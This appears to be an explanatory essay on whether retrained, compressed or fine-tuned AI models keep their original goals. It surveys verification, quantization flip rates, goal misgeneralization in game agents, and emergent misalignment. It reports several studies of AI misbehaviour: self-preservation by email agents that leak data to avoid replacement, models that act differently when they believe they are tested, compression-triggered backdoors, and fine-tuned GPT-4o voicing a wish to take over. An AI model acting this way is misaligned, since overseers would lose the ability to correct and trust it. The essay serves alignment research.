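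Language models have billions of weights, and their architecture, the transformer, is harder to reason about. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) shows that deciding whether two simplified transformers accept the same strings is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory required grows exponentially with their size. It also cites a proof by Sälzer and colleagues that verification is undecidable (no algorithm can settle every case) for transformers with the softmax attention that language models use, if their numbers can have unlimited precision.

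Real computers limit numerical precision, and *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) shows that a related verification problem becomes decidable under that limit. This doesn't help much in practice, because a model that reads 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of that length alone. Only a few researchers have worked on verifying transformers, according to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026).

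Checking whether two pieces of software run the same model in the same way is a narrower problem, and it is feasible for large models. It corresponds to the first change to the chess program, where the developers rewrote the code to make it faster. Zhan, Xia and Hu (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, compare two popular software packages for running language models. Since the trained weights are the same, their tool can match the calculations step by step without analysing what the weights do. For example, it detects that one package stores a table of weights with the rows and columns swapped. It found 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 new problems that developers later confirmed. The result isn't a complete proof, because the tool proves only some of the matching rules. Where a package combines several steps in one routine that the tool can't see inside, it can only test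 the rule on random inputs.

### Why training again doesn't produce an exact copy

Developers might hope to get an equivalent successor by repeating the original training. Jagielski and colleagues studied a similar problem, in which an attacker tries to copy a model by querying it, and distinguished three kinds of copy. A **functionally equivalent** copy gives the same output as the original on every input. A **high-fidelity** copy agrees with the original on inputs from a chosen distribution, including those the original gets wrong. An **accurate** copy gives correct answers to the task, whether or not it makes the same mistakes as the original.

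Training again gives at best the second kind, because it involves chance. The network starts with random weights and sees the examples in random order. Even if developers fix both, the results can differ, because graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time and computers round after each addition. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes out as 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 comes out as 1. Training can amplify such differences, because each step starts from the weights produced by the previous one.

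Jagielski and colleagues measured how often separately trained networks agree when classifying pictures of clothing. When the networks had the same starting weights and order of examples, so that only the hardware's randomness remained, they agreed on 93.7% of ordinary test pictures and 65.7% of random noise inputs. When the starting weights and order also varied, agreement fell only to 93.4% and 60.2%.

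Rounding affects finished networks too. Verifiers usually reason about an ideal network that computes with exact numbers, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that proving a property for the ideal network does not prove it for the network people actually run. The same weights can fail exact equivalence on two kinds of hardware because the outputs differ in the last decimal place, and that difference could change the model's choice when two options score almost equally.

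### What exact equivalence secures

For a frozen network, one whose weights will not change again, exact equivalence over all inputs is as strong a guarantee of unchanged behaviour as anyone could want. It covers the rare, high-stakes inputs along with the common ones. It preserves bad behaviour just as reliably, so a courier that would have forged signals when it got the chance will still do so. (Copies can still come into conflict if their goals refer to themselves, since they will be getting different inputs.)

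A successor that is exactly equivalent to the original model cannot make better decisions, so developers might require equivalence only on inputs where behaviour must not change. But a verifier needs a mathematical description of those inputs. Such a description is easy to write for aircraft speeds between two limits, but nobody knows how to write one for conversations in which a person's life is at risk.

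Exact equivalence also doesn't settle what happens if the network goes on learning. The argument for this comes from a calculation, not from an experiment. Suppose two versions of a courier's network score outcomes by deliveries, x₁, and "delivered" signals, x₂:

- Version A computes 1·ReLU(6x₁) + 2·ReLU(3x₂).
- Version B computes 2·ReLU(3x₁) + 1·ReLU(6x₂).

Both networks compute 6·ReLU(x₁) + 6·ReLU(x₂), so they agree on every input, including forged signals. Suppose someone then trains both on one example, a delivery that produces one signal, for which the networks output 12 and the trainer wants 13.

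Training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output. For a unit a·ReLU(bx) with x = 1, a small increase in a raises the output by b times as much, and a small increase in b raises it by a times as much. The unit's output therefore starts to rise at a rate proportional to a² + b². This sum is 13 for weights of 2 and 3, in either order, but 37 for weights of 1 and 6. The part that responds to deliveries grows faster in version A, and the part that responds to signals grows faster in version B.

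If the training steps are small, both networks reach 13 and stop learning. Version A then gives about 6.74 for a delivery and 6.26 for a signal, and version B gives the reverse. Before the training, both were indifferent between a delivery that the log fails to record and a forged signal with no delivery. Now version A picks the delivery and version B picks the forgery.

The calculation shows that networks computing the same function can start to behave differently after further training, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real networks or how large the differences are. Copying the weights exactly would avoid the problem in this example, though randomness in later training could still make the copies differ. A system that keeps learning would need a new proof after every update.

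## Measurements of compressed models against their originals

Developers can measure how closely a compressed language model matches its original by running both on the same text and counting the differences, though they can't prove that the two compute the same function. Quantization is a good test case because developers use it to save memory and time and want nothing else to change.

### Rounding the weights

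A language model usually stores each weight in 16 bits, which allows 65,536 different values. Quantization moves each weight to the nearest point on a much coarser grid. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, use a simple version. They divide the weights into groups and place 2ᵇ evenly spaced grid points between the smallest and largest weight in each group, where b is the number of bits. The spacing is

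s = (max − min) / (2ᵇ − 1).

The last column of the table is the sum of the four weights in a group, which is what a unit with those weights computes before ReLU if all four of its inputs are 1.

| Version | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.60 | −0.17 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 4 bits, steps of 0.1 | −0.60 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 2 bits, steps of 0.5 | −0.60 | −0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

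Real groups are larger. With 128 weights in a group, storing the spacing and the smallest weight adds only a quarter of a bit per weight, so 4-bit rounding uses 4.25 bits per weight. A model with 70 billion weights then needs about 37 gigabytes instead of 140. But rounding makes nearly every weight slightly wrong, and each layer's errors carry into the next.

### Equal accuracy, different answers

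Developers usually check a compressed model by comparing its accuracy with the original's on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared the answers one by one instead. A ten-question test shows why this matters:

| Questions | Original | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Right | Right |
| 6–7 | Right | Wrong |
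| 8–9 | Wrong | Right |
| 10 | Wrong | The same wrong answer |

Both versions get 7 out of 10, but four answers have changed. Each change is a flip, so the flip rate is 40%.

A compressed model can score the same as its original while getting different questions right. A 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 answered 77.2% of questions about everyday physical reasoning correctly, both with 16-bit weights and after one method rounded them to 4 bits. Yet 6.1% of its answers had flipped between right and wrong, about half in each direction. Across six quantization methods and seven benchmarks, accuracy rarely changed by more than two percentage points, but as many as 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one method, which rounded the weights to 8 bits and left the rest of the calculation at 16, kept flips below 1.5% in every test.

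Flips were more common on multi-step school maths problems. The 70-billion-weight Llama 2 went from 54.6% to 54.3% correct at 8 bits, but 14.3% of its answers flipped. Dutta and colleagues count only changes between right and wrong, so these figures leave out changes from one wrong answer to another. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, including those changes would add about 43% to the number of flips.

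The gains and losses nearly balance, which is odd because a right answer can change to any of three wrong ones, while a wrong answer can change to only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain that models are less sure of themselves when they are wrong. On MMLU, the large Llama 2 gave its chosen option an average lead of 0.76 in probability over the runner-up when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Rounding to 4 bits changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. Because it had more right answers to begin with, these changes were closer as shares of all questions, at about 3.2% and 4.9%. Their figures imply that about half of the wrong answers that changed became right. The net loss was 0.8 points.

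Newer models show the same pattern. Khan and T rounded Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, to 6 bits. The 6-bit copy got 67.6% of 8,398 questions right and an 8-bit copy got 67.5%, but the two gave different answers to 9.8% of the questions. For the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, 15.8% of the answers differed, with almost no difference in accuracy.

Dutta and colleagues argue that flips matter even when accuracy holds up, because people mostly use these models to write text, and the quality of the writing can fall while benchmark scores stay the same. They had GPT-4 grade replies in a test conversation out of ten, and the large Llama 2's average fell from 7.43 to 7.02 at 4 bits. When they read the replies themselves, they found that the 4-bit version often ignored instructions. For example, when asked to include only books published after 1980, it listed books from 1954. They acknowledge that this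 reading was subjective. Some smaller models also got higher grades after compression, which they attribute to noise in the grading. They regard flips as a warning that behaviour has changed, which may or may not make results visibly worse.

### Three ways to measure the difference

A flip records only that the first choice has changed. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and these probabilities can be compared directly. At position t in a text of T tokens, let pₜ(v) be the original's probability for token v and qₜ(v) the compressed model's. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, uses three measures:

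- **Flip rate** = (1/T) Σₜ [argmax pₜ ≠ argmax qₜ]. The bracket counts 1 when the two models' most probable tokens differ and 0 otherwise.
- **Total variation** = (1/T) Σₜ ½ Σᵥ |pₜ(v) − qₜ(v)|. This is the average amount of probability that would have to move from some tokens to others to turn one model's prediction into the other's.
- **KL divergence** = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log(pₜ(v) / qₜ(v)). This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that de Blanc used to compare world models.

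The tester gives both models the same preceding text at every position, even where one of them would have produced something else. Otherwise, after a single changed word, the models would be continuing different texts, and the tester couldn't tell which later differences came from the rounding.

Suppose a language model runs the courier service and has two choices to make:

| Choice | Original | Compressed | Flip | Total variation | KL |
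|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill road or valley road | 55% / 45% | 45% / 55% | Yes | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Deliver or forge signals | 95% / 5% | 75% / 25% | No | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The flip on the first line is between two roads the original rated almost equally. The second line has no flip, but the compressed courier would still forge signals five times as often as the original, because chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. A tester who recorded only flips would miss this increase.

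### How divergence turns into flips

Felicio compared 802 altered copies of 19 open models with their originals on five collections of text. The copies had been altered in nine main ways, including several methods of rounding, removing weights or whole layers, and adding random noise to the weights. In nearly every case, the flip rate was close to the total variation. The median ratio was 1.05, and 95% of the ratios lay between 0.89 and 1.29. A total variation of 0.02 therefore means roughly 2% of the model's first choices have changed, whichever method the developers used.

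KL divergence is harder to interpret. Suppose compression shifts the token scores by a small amount ε. The gap between the top two scores shifts in proportion to ε, so flips and total variation do too. KL is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, and near its minimum a smooth function grows with the square of the distance from it. KL therefore grows with ε², and flips grow roughly with the square root of KL, so cutting KL to a quarter only about halves the flips. This relation holds well for mild compression but breaks down at around 2 bits per weight, where nearly every choice flips.

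The same average KL can also mean very different numbers of flips in different kinds of text, because the square root applies to each token's KL before averaging. Suppose every token in one text has a KL of 0.01, while in another text one token in 16 has a KL of 0.16 and the rest have a KL of zero. Both texts average 0.01, but the square roots average 0.1 in the first and 0.4 / 16 = 0.025 in the second, so we should expect about a quarter as many flips in the second.

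Maths solutions resemble the second text, because most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence. Ordinary prose is closer to the first. Felicio found that the number of flips per unit of √KL varied fourfold across models and texts, and that this averaging effect explained most of the variation. When two compressed models come from reports on different models and texts, and their flip rates differ by at least 10%, the one with the lower KL has more flips in 11% of cases, while the one with the lower total variation has more flips in about 1%.

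Felicio also proved a limit on how many flips a given total variation allows. Suppose the original's favourite token leads every other token by at least δ in probability. No token's probability can change by more than the total variation at that position. By the earlier rule about leads, another token can therefore overtake the favourite only if the total variation there is at least δ/2. Now choose any threshold h, and let F(h) be the share of positions where the lead is below h. A position with a larger lead can flip only if its total variation is at least h/2, and if the average is TV, at most a share 2·TV / h of positions can reach that level. It follows that

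flip rate ≤ F(h) + 2·TV / h.

This limit is very loose. Suppose the total variation is 0.02 and 5% of positions have a lead below 0.4. The limit then allows 15% of choices to flip (5% + 10%), while the usual ratio gives about 2%. In Felicio's measurements, the median copy flipped only 16% as many choices as the limit allowed.

The bound is loose because it has to cover a change that puts its whole effect where it can flip the most choices. Compression instead disturbs the scores much as random noise would, widening the gap between the top two tokens about as often as it narrows it. The ratio near one is therefore a property of compression and isn't guaranteed. Felicio registered the prediction that the ratio would also be near one on computer code before testing it, and the prediction held for all eight models. In a later test, however, the ratio fell to about 0.91 on code for one new model.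 Felicio warns against assuming that the ratio stays near one under fine-tuning, which pushes a model in a particular direction.

### Compression that is "statistically lossless"

Since chatbots choose tokens partly at random, even an unchanged model gets slightly different benchmark scores each time. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, put this variation at about 1% and ask how far a model can be compressed before the difference stands out from it. They use two criteria. A compressed model is task-lossless if it keeps at least 99% of the original's benchmark accuracy. It is distribution-lossless if its next-token probabilities overlap with the original's by about 99% on average. The overlap at each position is

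Σᵥ min(pₜ(v), qₜ(v)) = 1 − (total variation at t),

which is also the highest rate at which the two models could pick the same token if someone coordinated their random draws as well as possible.

Their method gives more bits to the layers where rounding does the most damage. With it, four models with 8 to 70 billion weights needed an average of 3.3 to 4.7 bits per weight to be task-lossless and 5.0 to 6.6 to be distribution-lossless. Benchmarks can therefore miss quite large differences. When Helcig and colleagues tested a 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 made with another method, it kept 99.9% of the original's accuracy, but its probabilities overlapped with the original's by only 95.4%. They also found that a task-lossless version of Qwen3-8B wrote 2.2% more reasoning than the original before answering maths questions, with no loss of accuracy, while the distribution-lossless version wrote no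 more than the original.

They then compared the models' choices of individual tokens. The original Qwen3-8B wrote responses to 15 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. They ran the distribution-lossless version on the same text to see which token it would have chosen at each point. The two models made the same choice for 6,407 of 6,531 tokens, or 98.1%, but every response contained at least one difference. The number ranged from one in a cookie recipe to 20 in an explanation of mRNA vaccines.

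Helcig and colleagues describe the other 124 choices as minor differences of style, such as synonyms and punctuation, and say that none altered a fact. Many do look harmless, such as "a" for "the". Others are harder to judge from the token alone. The compressed model chose "through" where the original had "and", and "instructions" where the original had "genetic". "Genetic instructions" and "instructions" could begin the same explanation, but we can't be sure without seeing how the compressed model would have finished the sentence. The comparison doesn't show this, because it continued from the original's token each time. A single token can also reverse an answer, as when "can" becomes "cannot".

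The prompts were requests for things such as code, derivations, essays, a recipe and the solution to a river-crossing puzzle. None was a request the model should refuse or one that made it choose between people's interests, so the 124 changes could hardly have revealed a difference in values.

### Trivial changes and changes in values

An average counts every changed choice equally. Suppose a compressed courier differs from the original in 190 of 10,000 decisions. All 190 could be choices between equally good roads, or all 190 could be occasions when it had the chance to forge signals. The flip rate is 1.9% either way. (Stake-weighted agreement would tell the two cases apart.)

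Felicio gives a real example of the same amount of change having very different effects. Two ways of removing weights from Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion weights, produced the same KL divergence on maths problems and nearly the same flip rate, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8 points.

Dutta and colleagues found that answers change mainly where the original model was nearly undecided, which gives some reason to expect most flips to be trivial. A model that firmly refuses to help with a crime will probably still refuse after mild rounding. But if the original only just refused, rounding can flip that refusal as easily as it flips a near-tie between two synonyms, and the change may matter a great deal.

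Flips from rounding are also weak evidence of a new goal. Khan and T added random noise to the weights of Qwen3-0.6B, matching the size of the errors from 4-bit rounding. The noisy copies answered between 45% and 68% of the questions differently from the original, compared with 51% for the rounded copy. Rounding also made the model less competent, lowering its accuracy from 49.5% to 36.8%. But a model can lose competence and keep the same goal, and errors that act like random noise seem unlikely to give it a coherent new one.

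That argument holds only if nobody has designed the model to behave differently when compressed. Researchers have built models that pass checks at full precision but misbehave after compression.

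## Training experiments in which agents behave alike and pursue different goals

Rounding a model's weights acts much like random noise, so it is unlikely to produce a competent system with a new goal. Training is more likely to do so, because it pushes the weights in a particular direction and reinforces whatever earns reward. In several experiments, agents learned to play a game skilfully but pursued a goal their designers never intended, and their behaviour on the training levels didn't reveal this. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

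### Why training leaves the goal open

In reinforcement learning, the designer's goal affects the network only through the rewards. Suppose an agent is learning a game in which a coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level. One reward function, R, rewards touching the coin, and another, R′, rewards reaching the end. On every training level, the two functions give identical rewards at the same moments. If someone replaced R with R′ and reran the training with the same random numbers, every adjustment to the weights would be the same, and the two runs would produce identical networks. The finished network therefore can't depend on which of the two goals the designer wanted.

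The dispatch office could not tell its two couriers apart because of this same ambiguity. In training, the ambiguity affects which goal the agent learns as well as what an observer can find out about that goal.

When the coin is no longer at the end of the level, the agent's behavior depends partly on chance and partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) suggest two conditions for the failure. Training has to be varied enough to teach skills that carry over to new levels, and there has to be a proxy, a goal that coincides with the intended one in training but not later. They think that almost every real-world problem requires varied training and that proxies are common in complex environments.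 They expect networks to learn a proxy when it relies on simpler features than the intended goal or brings reward more often.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game for testing whether agents can cope with levels they haven't seen. The character starts on the far left and gets a reward only for reaching the coin on the far right, with obstacles and monsters in between.

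Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps, and the agents learned to reach the coin reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still dodged the monsters and jumped the gaps, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This happened consistently across training runs with different random seeds.

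An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so its score can be misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. A simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got the coin in 55.5% of them. The trained agent got it in 59.1%, and its small advantage may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from a partly learned goal of getting the coin. On one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

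Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the failure with a different training algorithm and then made the coin invisible. Their agent scored almost the same as before, so it had not been steering towards the coin. The coin may still have slightly influenced Langosco and colleagues' agent, which missed it less often than an agent that ignored it would have.

The failure became much rarer when the coin's position varied during training. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing so in just 2% of them greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. An agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in it.

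### One agent, two proxies

Langosco and colleagues trained a policy, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and so helps to improve the policy. The critic gave much higher estimates near the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference on average.

The researchers then made the end wall passable. The policy kept moving right, through the wall, all 114 times it got that far. An agent that followed its critic would have stopped just before the wall, where the coin had always been, because the critic's estimate was highest there.

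This complicates the search for a goal representation. An examiner who read the agent's goal from its critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour, even though the critic looks like the natural place to find a goal because it resembles the estimate e in the searching chess program. The finished agent doesn't need its critic to play.

### Mazes and random seeds

Langosco and colleagues found the same failure in mazes. A mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and when they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. Spreading the cheese over a small area around the corner during training helped less than spreading the coins had in CoinRun, and the mouse kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

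In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere. The test offered a yellow gem and a red line, so the agent could match either the colour or the shape of its old target. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although nothing in its training had made colour the right choice. This figure excludes trials in which the red line blocked the way to the gem.

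Agents trained on the same task can also develop different preferences. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a simpler maze, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the choice of training levels. Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem. Most of the 100 agents were still good at getting through the maze.

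Their explanation is that the agents received each image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels, so an agent could learn to find the yellow line through either. An agent that relied on red could detect the yellow gem but not a green line, while one that relied on green could detect both and tended to choose the line. The apparent preference for shape therefore depended mostly on which channel the agent happened to use. However, the measured channel preference accounted for only 56% of the variation in a related choice between a yellow gem and a red line.

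Some differences between agents were rare. Of 512 agents that had learned to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Developers who retrain a model with the same recipe could therefore get a successor that passes all the old tests but pursues a different goal, and they might not see this happen in a handful of trial runs.

### A network that may not represent the coin

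Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained one CoinRun agent with the coin always at the end of the level and an expert agent with the coin in random places. They wanted the first agent to ask the expert for a move whenever something was unusual. But when its requests depended on how uncertain it was about its next action, it rarely asked when it met a coin in the middle of a level. It usually asked after reaching the right-hand wall, when it had already missed the coin.

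To find out why, the researchers used the levels with moved coins to train two controllers to decide when the expert should take over. One received the raw image, and the other received only the first agent's internal features, the numbers its network had computed from the image.

| What the controller saw | Help requested, coin present | Help requested, coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
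| Agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The first controller had learned to respond to the coin. The second asked for help near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be, whether or not a coin was in sight. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state probably doesn't represent the coin.

That evidence is indirect, because asking near ledges worked very well and the second controller may have gained little from using information about the coin, even if it was there. Langosco and colleagues also found that the pixels showing the coin occasionally affected their critic's estimate. A stronger test would be to train a simple program to predict from the internal features alone whether a coin is visible, and see whether it fails.

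If Trinh and colleagues are right, the two agents show what each standard can detect. Suppose the expert is the successor. On ordinary levels, both agents should reach the coin, so a test that compares results would pass the successor. A test for exact functional equivalence would fail the successor, but it would also fail an agent that runs to the end like the original and takes a slightly different path. An examiner who compared goal representations could notice that the successor's network tracks the coin and the original's doesn't, perhaps before anyone thought of moving the coin. But the examiner would have to show that the original lacks this representation, which is harder than finding one that is present.

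### Goals or habits

These agents may have something simpler than goals. The CoinRun agent might only have a habit of moving right, and the maze agents might have a habit of approaching anything that is bright in one colour channel.

The habit would have to be sophisticated, since the agent adjusts its jumps to obstacles on levels it has never seen. Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test to distinguish a goal from a habit. It compares how probable a path is if it came from an agent heading for some target with how probable it is if it came from a fixed rule that turns what is in front of the agent into a move. In a simple grid, the test gave paths to the target's former location a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed, and paths that began with aimless wandering about 7%. But the researchers generated these paths with a script, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical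 in complex environments, so the test doesn't establish whether the CoinRun agent has a goal or a habit.

Shah and colleagues avoid the question by defining goals through behaviour. They count a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal in some setting if the system achieves that goal well there, even if it has no internal representation of the goal or desire to pursue it. This definition is enough to predict what the system will do in that setting. If a courier competently delivers to the wrong address, its owner has the same problem whether the cause is a goal or a habit.

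The distinction between a goal and a bundle of habits matters for the standard of preserving goal representations, because a bundle of habits may contain no goal representation to compare. Researchers have steered a similar maze agent by editing its activations, which suggests that some of these networks do contain one. The distinction also matters for self-improving AI, because the theorems about agents that protect their goals apply to agents that evaluate future outcomes, and a habit of running right gives an agent no reason to build a successor that runs right.

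Researchers also designed most of these experiments to produce the failure, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge about many of their own examples, so the experiments provide little evidence of how common it is. The failure arose without being designed in one experiment, where an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following and accumulated penalties, even though its input included its past rewards.

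### Language models

A large language model has shown the same pattern as the small game agents. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, which has 280 billion weights, ten worked examples of evaluating sums such as "x + y − 3", in which the model asked for each unknown value before answering. Every example had exactly two unknowns. When the sum had none, as in 6 + 2, Gopher would ask redundant questions such as "What's 6?". The examples were consistent both with asking only when necessary and with always asking at least one question.

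Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, on artificial documents about the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained the preferences by the value of affordable things, and the other's by a liking for American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese.

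The researchers next asked both models about topics the fine-tuning hadn't covered. The first model consistently preferred cheaper options in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the second favoured pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. These results are averages over four training runs. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly, so the same conversations had strengthened a different value in each model.

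The experiment shows that identical fine-tuning can leave two models with different preferences, and that a test about cheese couldn't reveal the difference. It doesn't show that a model would acquire an unwanted value by accident, because the researchers chose these values and put them in the documents.

Li and colleagues then tried the method on company email agents that discover they may be replaced and have a chance to prevent it by, for example, leaking data. Documents explaining why a model shouldn't act this way, combined with fine-tuning on simple conversations, cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning with written reasoning but without the documents cut the rates only to 48% and 14%.

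Other results suggest that differences of this kind can be shallow. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, the same five rules with different justifications. The first model learned the rules without a reason, the second learned that they were binding because its constitution assigned them, and the third learned that four of them followed from the fifth, which was to favour America. Another rule was to prefer certain cheeses. The trained models almost always picked those cheeses and chose American companies over foreign ones. When asked why, the second model cited its constitution and the third cited benefits to America.

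The researchers then trained the models further, rewarding them for breaking the rules. The justification made little difference to how well the models withstood this training or how they scored on tests of honesty and misalignment. Perhaps the models had learned different explanations but not different goals. The tests may also have missed a difference, since they mostly measured whether models followed rules they all shared. Li and colleagues instead asked about topics on which the two values led to different answers.

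Later training can also remove what a model learned from earlier documents. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, training on documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in closely related situations, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. The two values in the cheese experiment therefore might not survive everything a developer does to a model before release.

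### More varied training

One remedy is to train the agent in some situations where the intended goal and the proxy lead to different actions. This worked in CoinRun because the researchers knew that the coin's position mattered. Even with that knowledge, they needed to include enough of these situations.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why a few training levels with the cheese away from its usual corner may not be enough to teach a mouse to pursue the cheese. Suppose these levels make up a share α of training, and the mouse can earn between 0 and 1 on each level. A mouse that ignores the cheese and always heads for the corner loses at most 1 on each of these levels and nothing on the others, so its average is at most α below the best possible. Training rarely reaches the exact optimum. If it can stop anywhere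 within ε of the best average, it can produce this mouse whenever α ≤ ε. With one such level in 1,000, the mouse loses at most 0.001 on average by ignoring the cheese.

The argument shows that training can produce the wrong goal, and in experiments it did. Ordinary training kept producing the wrong goal until the two goals required different behavior in about 10% of the levels in two of the games, and about 1% in a third. In CoinRun, having such levels make up 2% of the total had already helped greatly, so no single percentage seems safe for every task.

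Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training against regret, the gap between the reward a policy gets on a level and the most any policy could get there. An adversary picks the levels where regret is highest, so the designers don't have to know what the proxy is. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps choosing levels with the cheese somewhere else, and these levels stop being rare. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average reward on any mix of the available levels is also within ε of the best possible.

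In the maze with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods taught the right goal when only 1% of the original levels had the cheese elsewhere. But these methods need an adversary that can find or create the relevant levels and estimate regret well, and a reward that is correct on those levels. In a game with keys and chests, poor regret estimates made one version do worse than ordinary training.

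Armstrong and colleagues instead tried asking a person which goal the agent should have. Their agent first explored 50 levels in which the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward. Their company's proprietary algorithm then produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the end of the level. A person could choose between them by looking at pictures of what each would count as success. After further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of test levels, up from 59.1%. The company was testing its own product on one game, and the method required access to the new levels in advance.

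All these remedies need some access to situations in which the goals would lead to different behavior. Shah and colleagues doubt that designers can anticipate every kind of variation that matters, because many features of the world stay the same throughout training. They imagine an assistant that learned to schedule a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she tended to meet her friends in restaurants. It could have learned either to book restaurants or to arrange whatever she preferred, and nobody collecting its training data in 2019 would have thought to include a pandemic.

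Being in training can be one of these constant features. Some models behave differently when they infer that they are being tested or trained. Khursheed and colleagues cite a Claude model that kept attacking real targets while arguing that the targets were simulated.

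## Experiments in which fine-tuning or self-revision changed untested behaviour

Developers usually improve a finished language model by fine-tuning it, then test the skill they wanted to improve. Training on one narrow task can also change how the model responds to other kinds of requests, and testing only that skill won't reveal those changes.

Several experiments have found that fine-tuning or self-revision changed untested behaviour. They show less clearly what kind of change occurred, which matters for judging whether the model still has the same goals.

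### Four explanations for the same behaviour

Suppose a courier comes back from fine-tuning and starts dumping parcels at the roadside, which lets it finish early. At least four different changes could explain this:

| What changed | What it is | How an examiner could tell |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction | Text the system reads before it acts | Delete the text, and the dumping stops |
| A habit | A fixed response to a kind of situation | Make dumping slower than delivering, and it still dumps |
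| A persona | A character the model can adopt, with its own manner and opinions | Change the context so that it plays another character, and the dumping stops along with the rest of the act |
| A goal | An outcome that its choices are directed at | Prevent dumping, and it finds another way to finish early |

The categories overlap because an instruction can give a system a goal, and a persona can include one. Telling them apart requires an intervention, but most of these experiments only measured how often the new behaviour occurred.

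### Harmless data and weaker safety

Qi and co-authors reported in 2024 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the training data are harmless. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that keep updating themselves, lists this as a risk because successor models may inherit the weakness.

According to Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Rim and co-authors later found that harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Small models that use only some of their weights for each token were less vulnerable. Schreiber and Goldstein also saw some deterioration in models they had trained to write secure code.

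A rise like this is weak evidence of a new goal. If every training example shows an assistant doing what somebody asked, the model may have got into the habit of complying. Some of its old refusals may also have been close calls that a small change in the weights could reverse, just as rounding them can. But because of this effect, the original model isn't a fair control in experiments meant to show that a particular kind of data changes a model's values. Those experiments need to compare the result with a model trained on harmless data.

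### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and co-authors fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming requests answered with code that contained security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to express a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world when asked unrelated questions, although nothing of the kind appeared in the training data. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

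*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not arise in control models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the data presented as educational. This suggests that insecure code alone wasn't responsible. Perhaps the model had learned something about the kind of assistant that hands over flawed code without mentioning the flaws.

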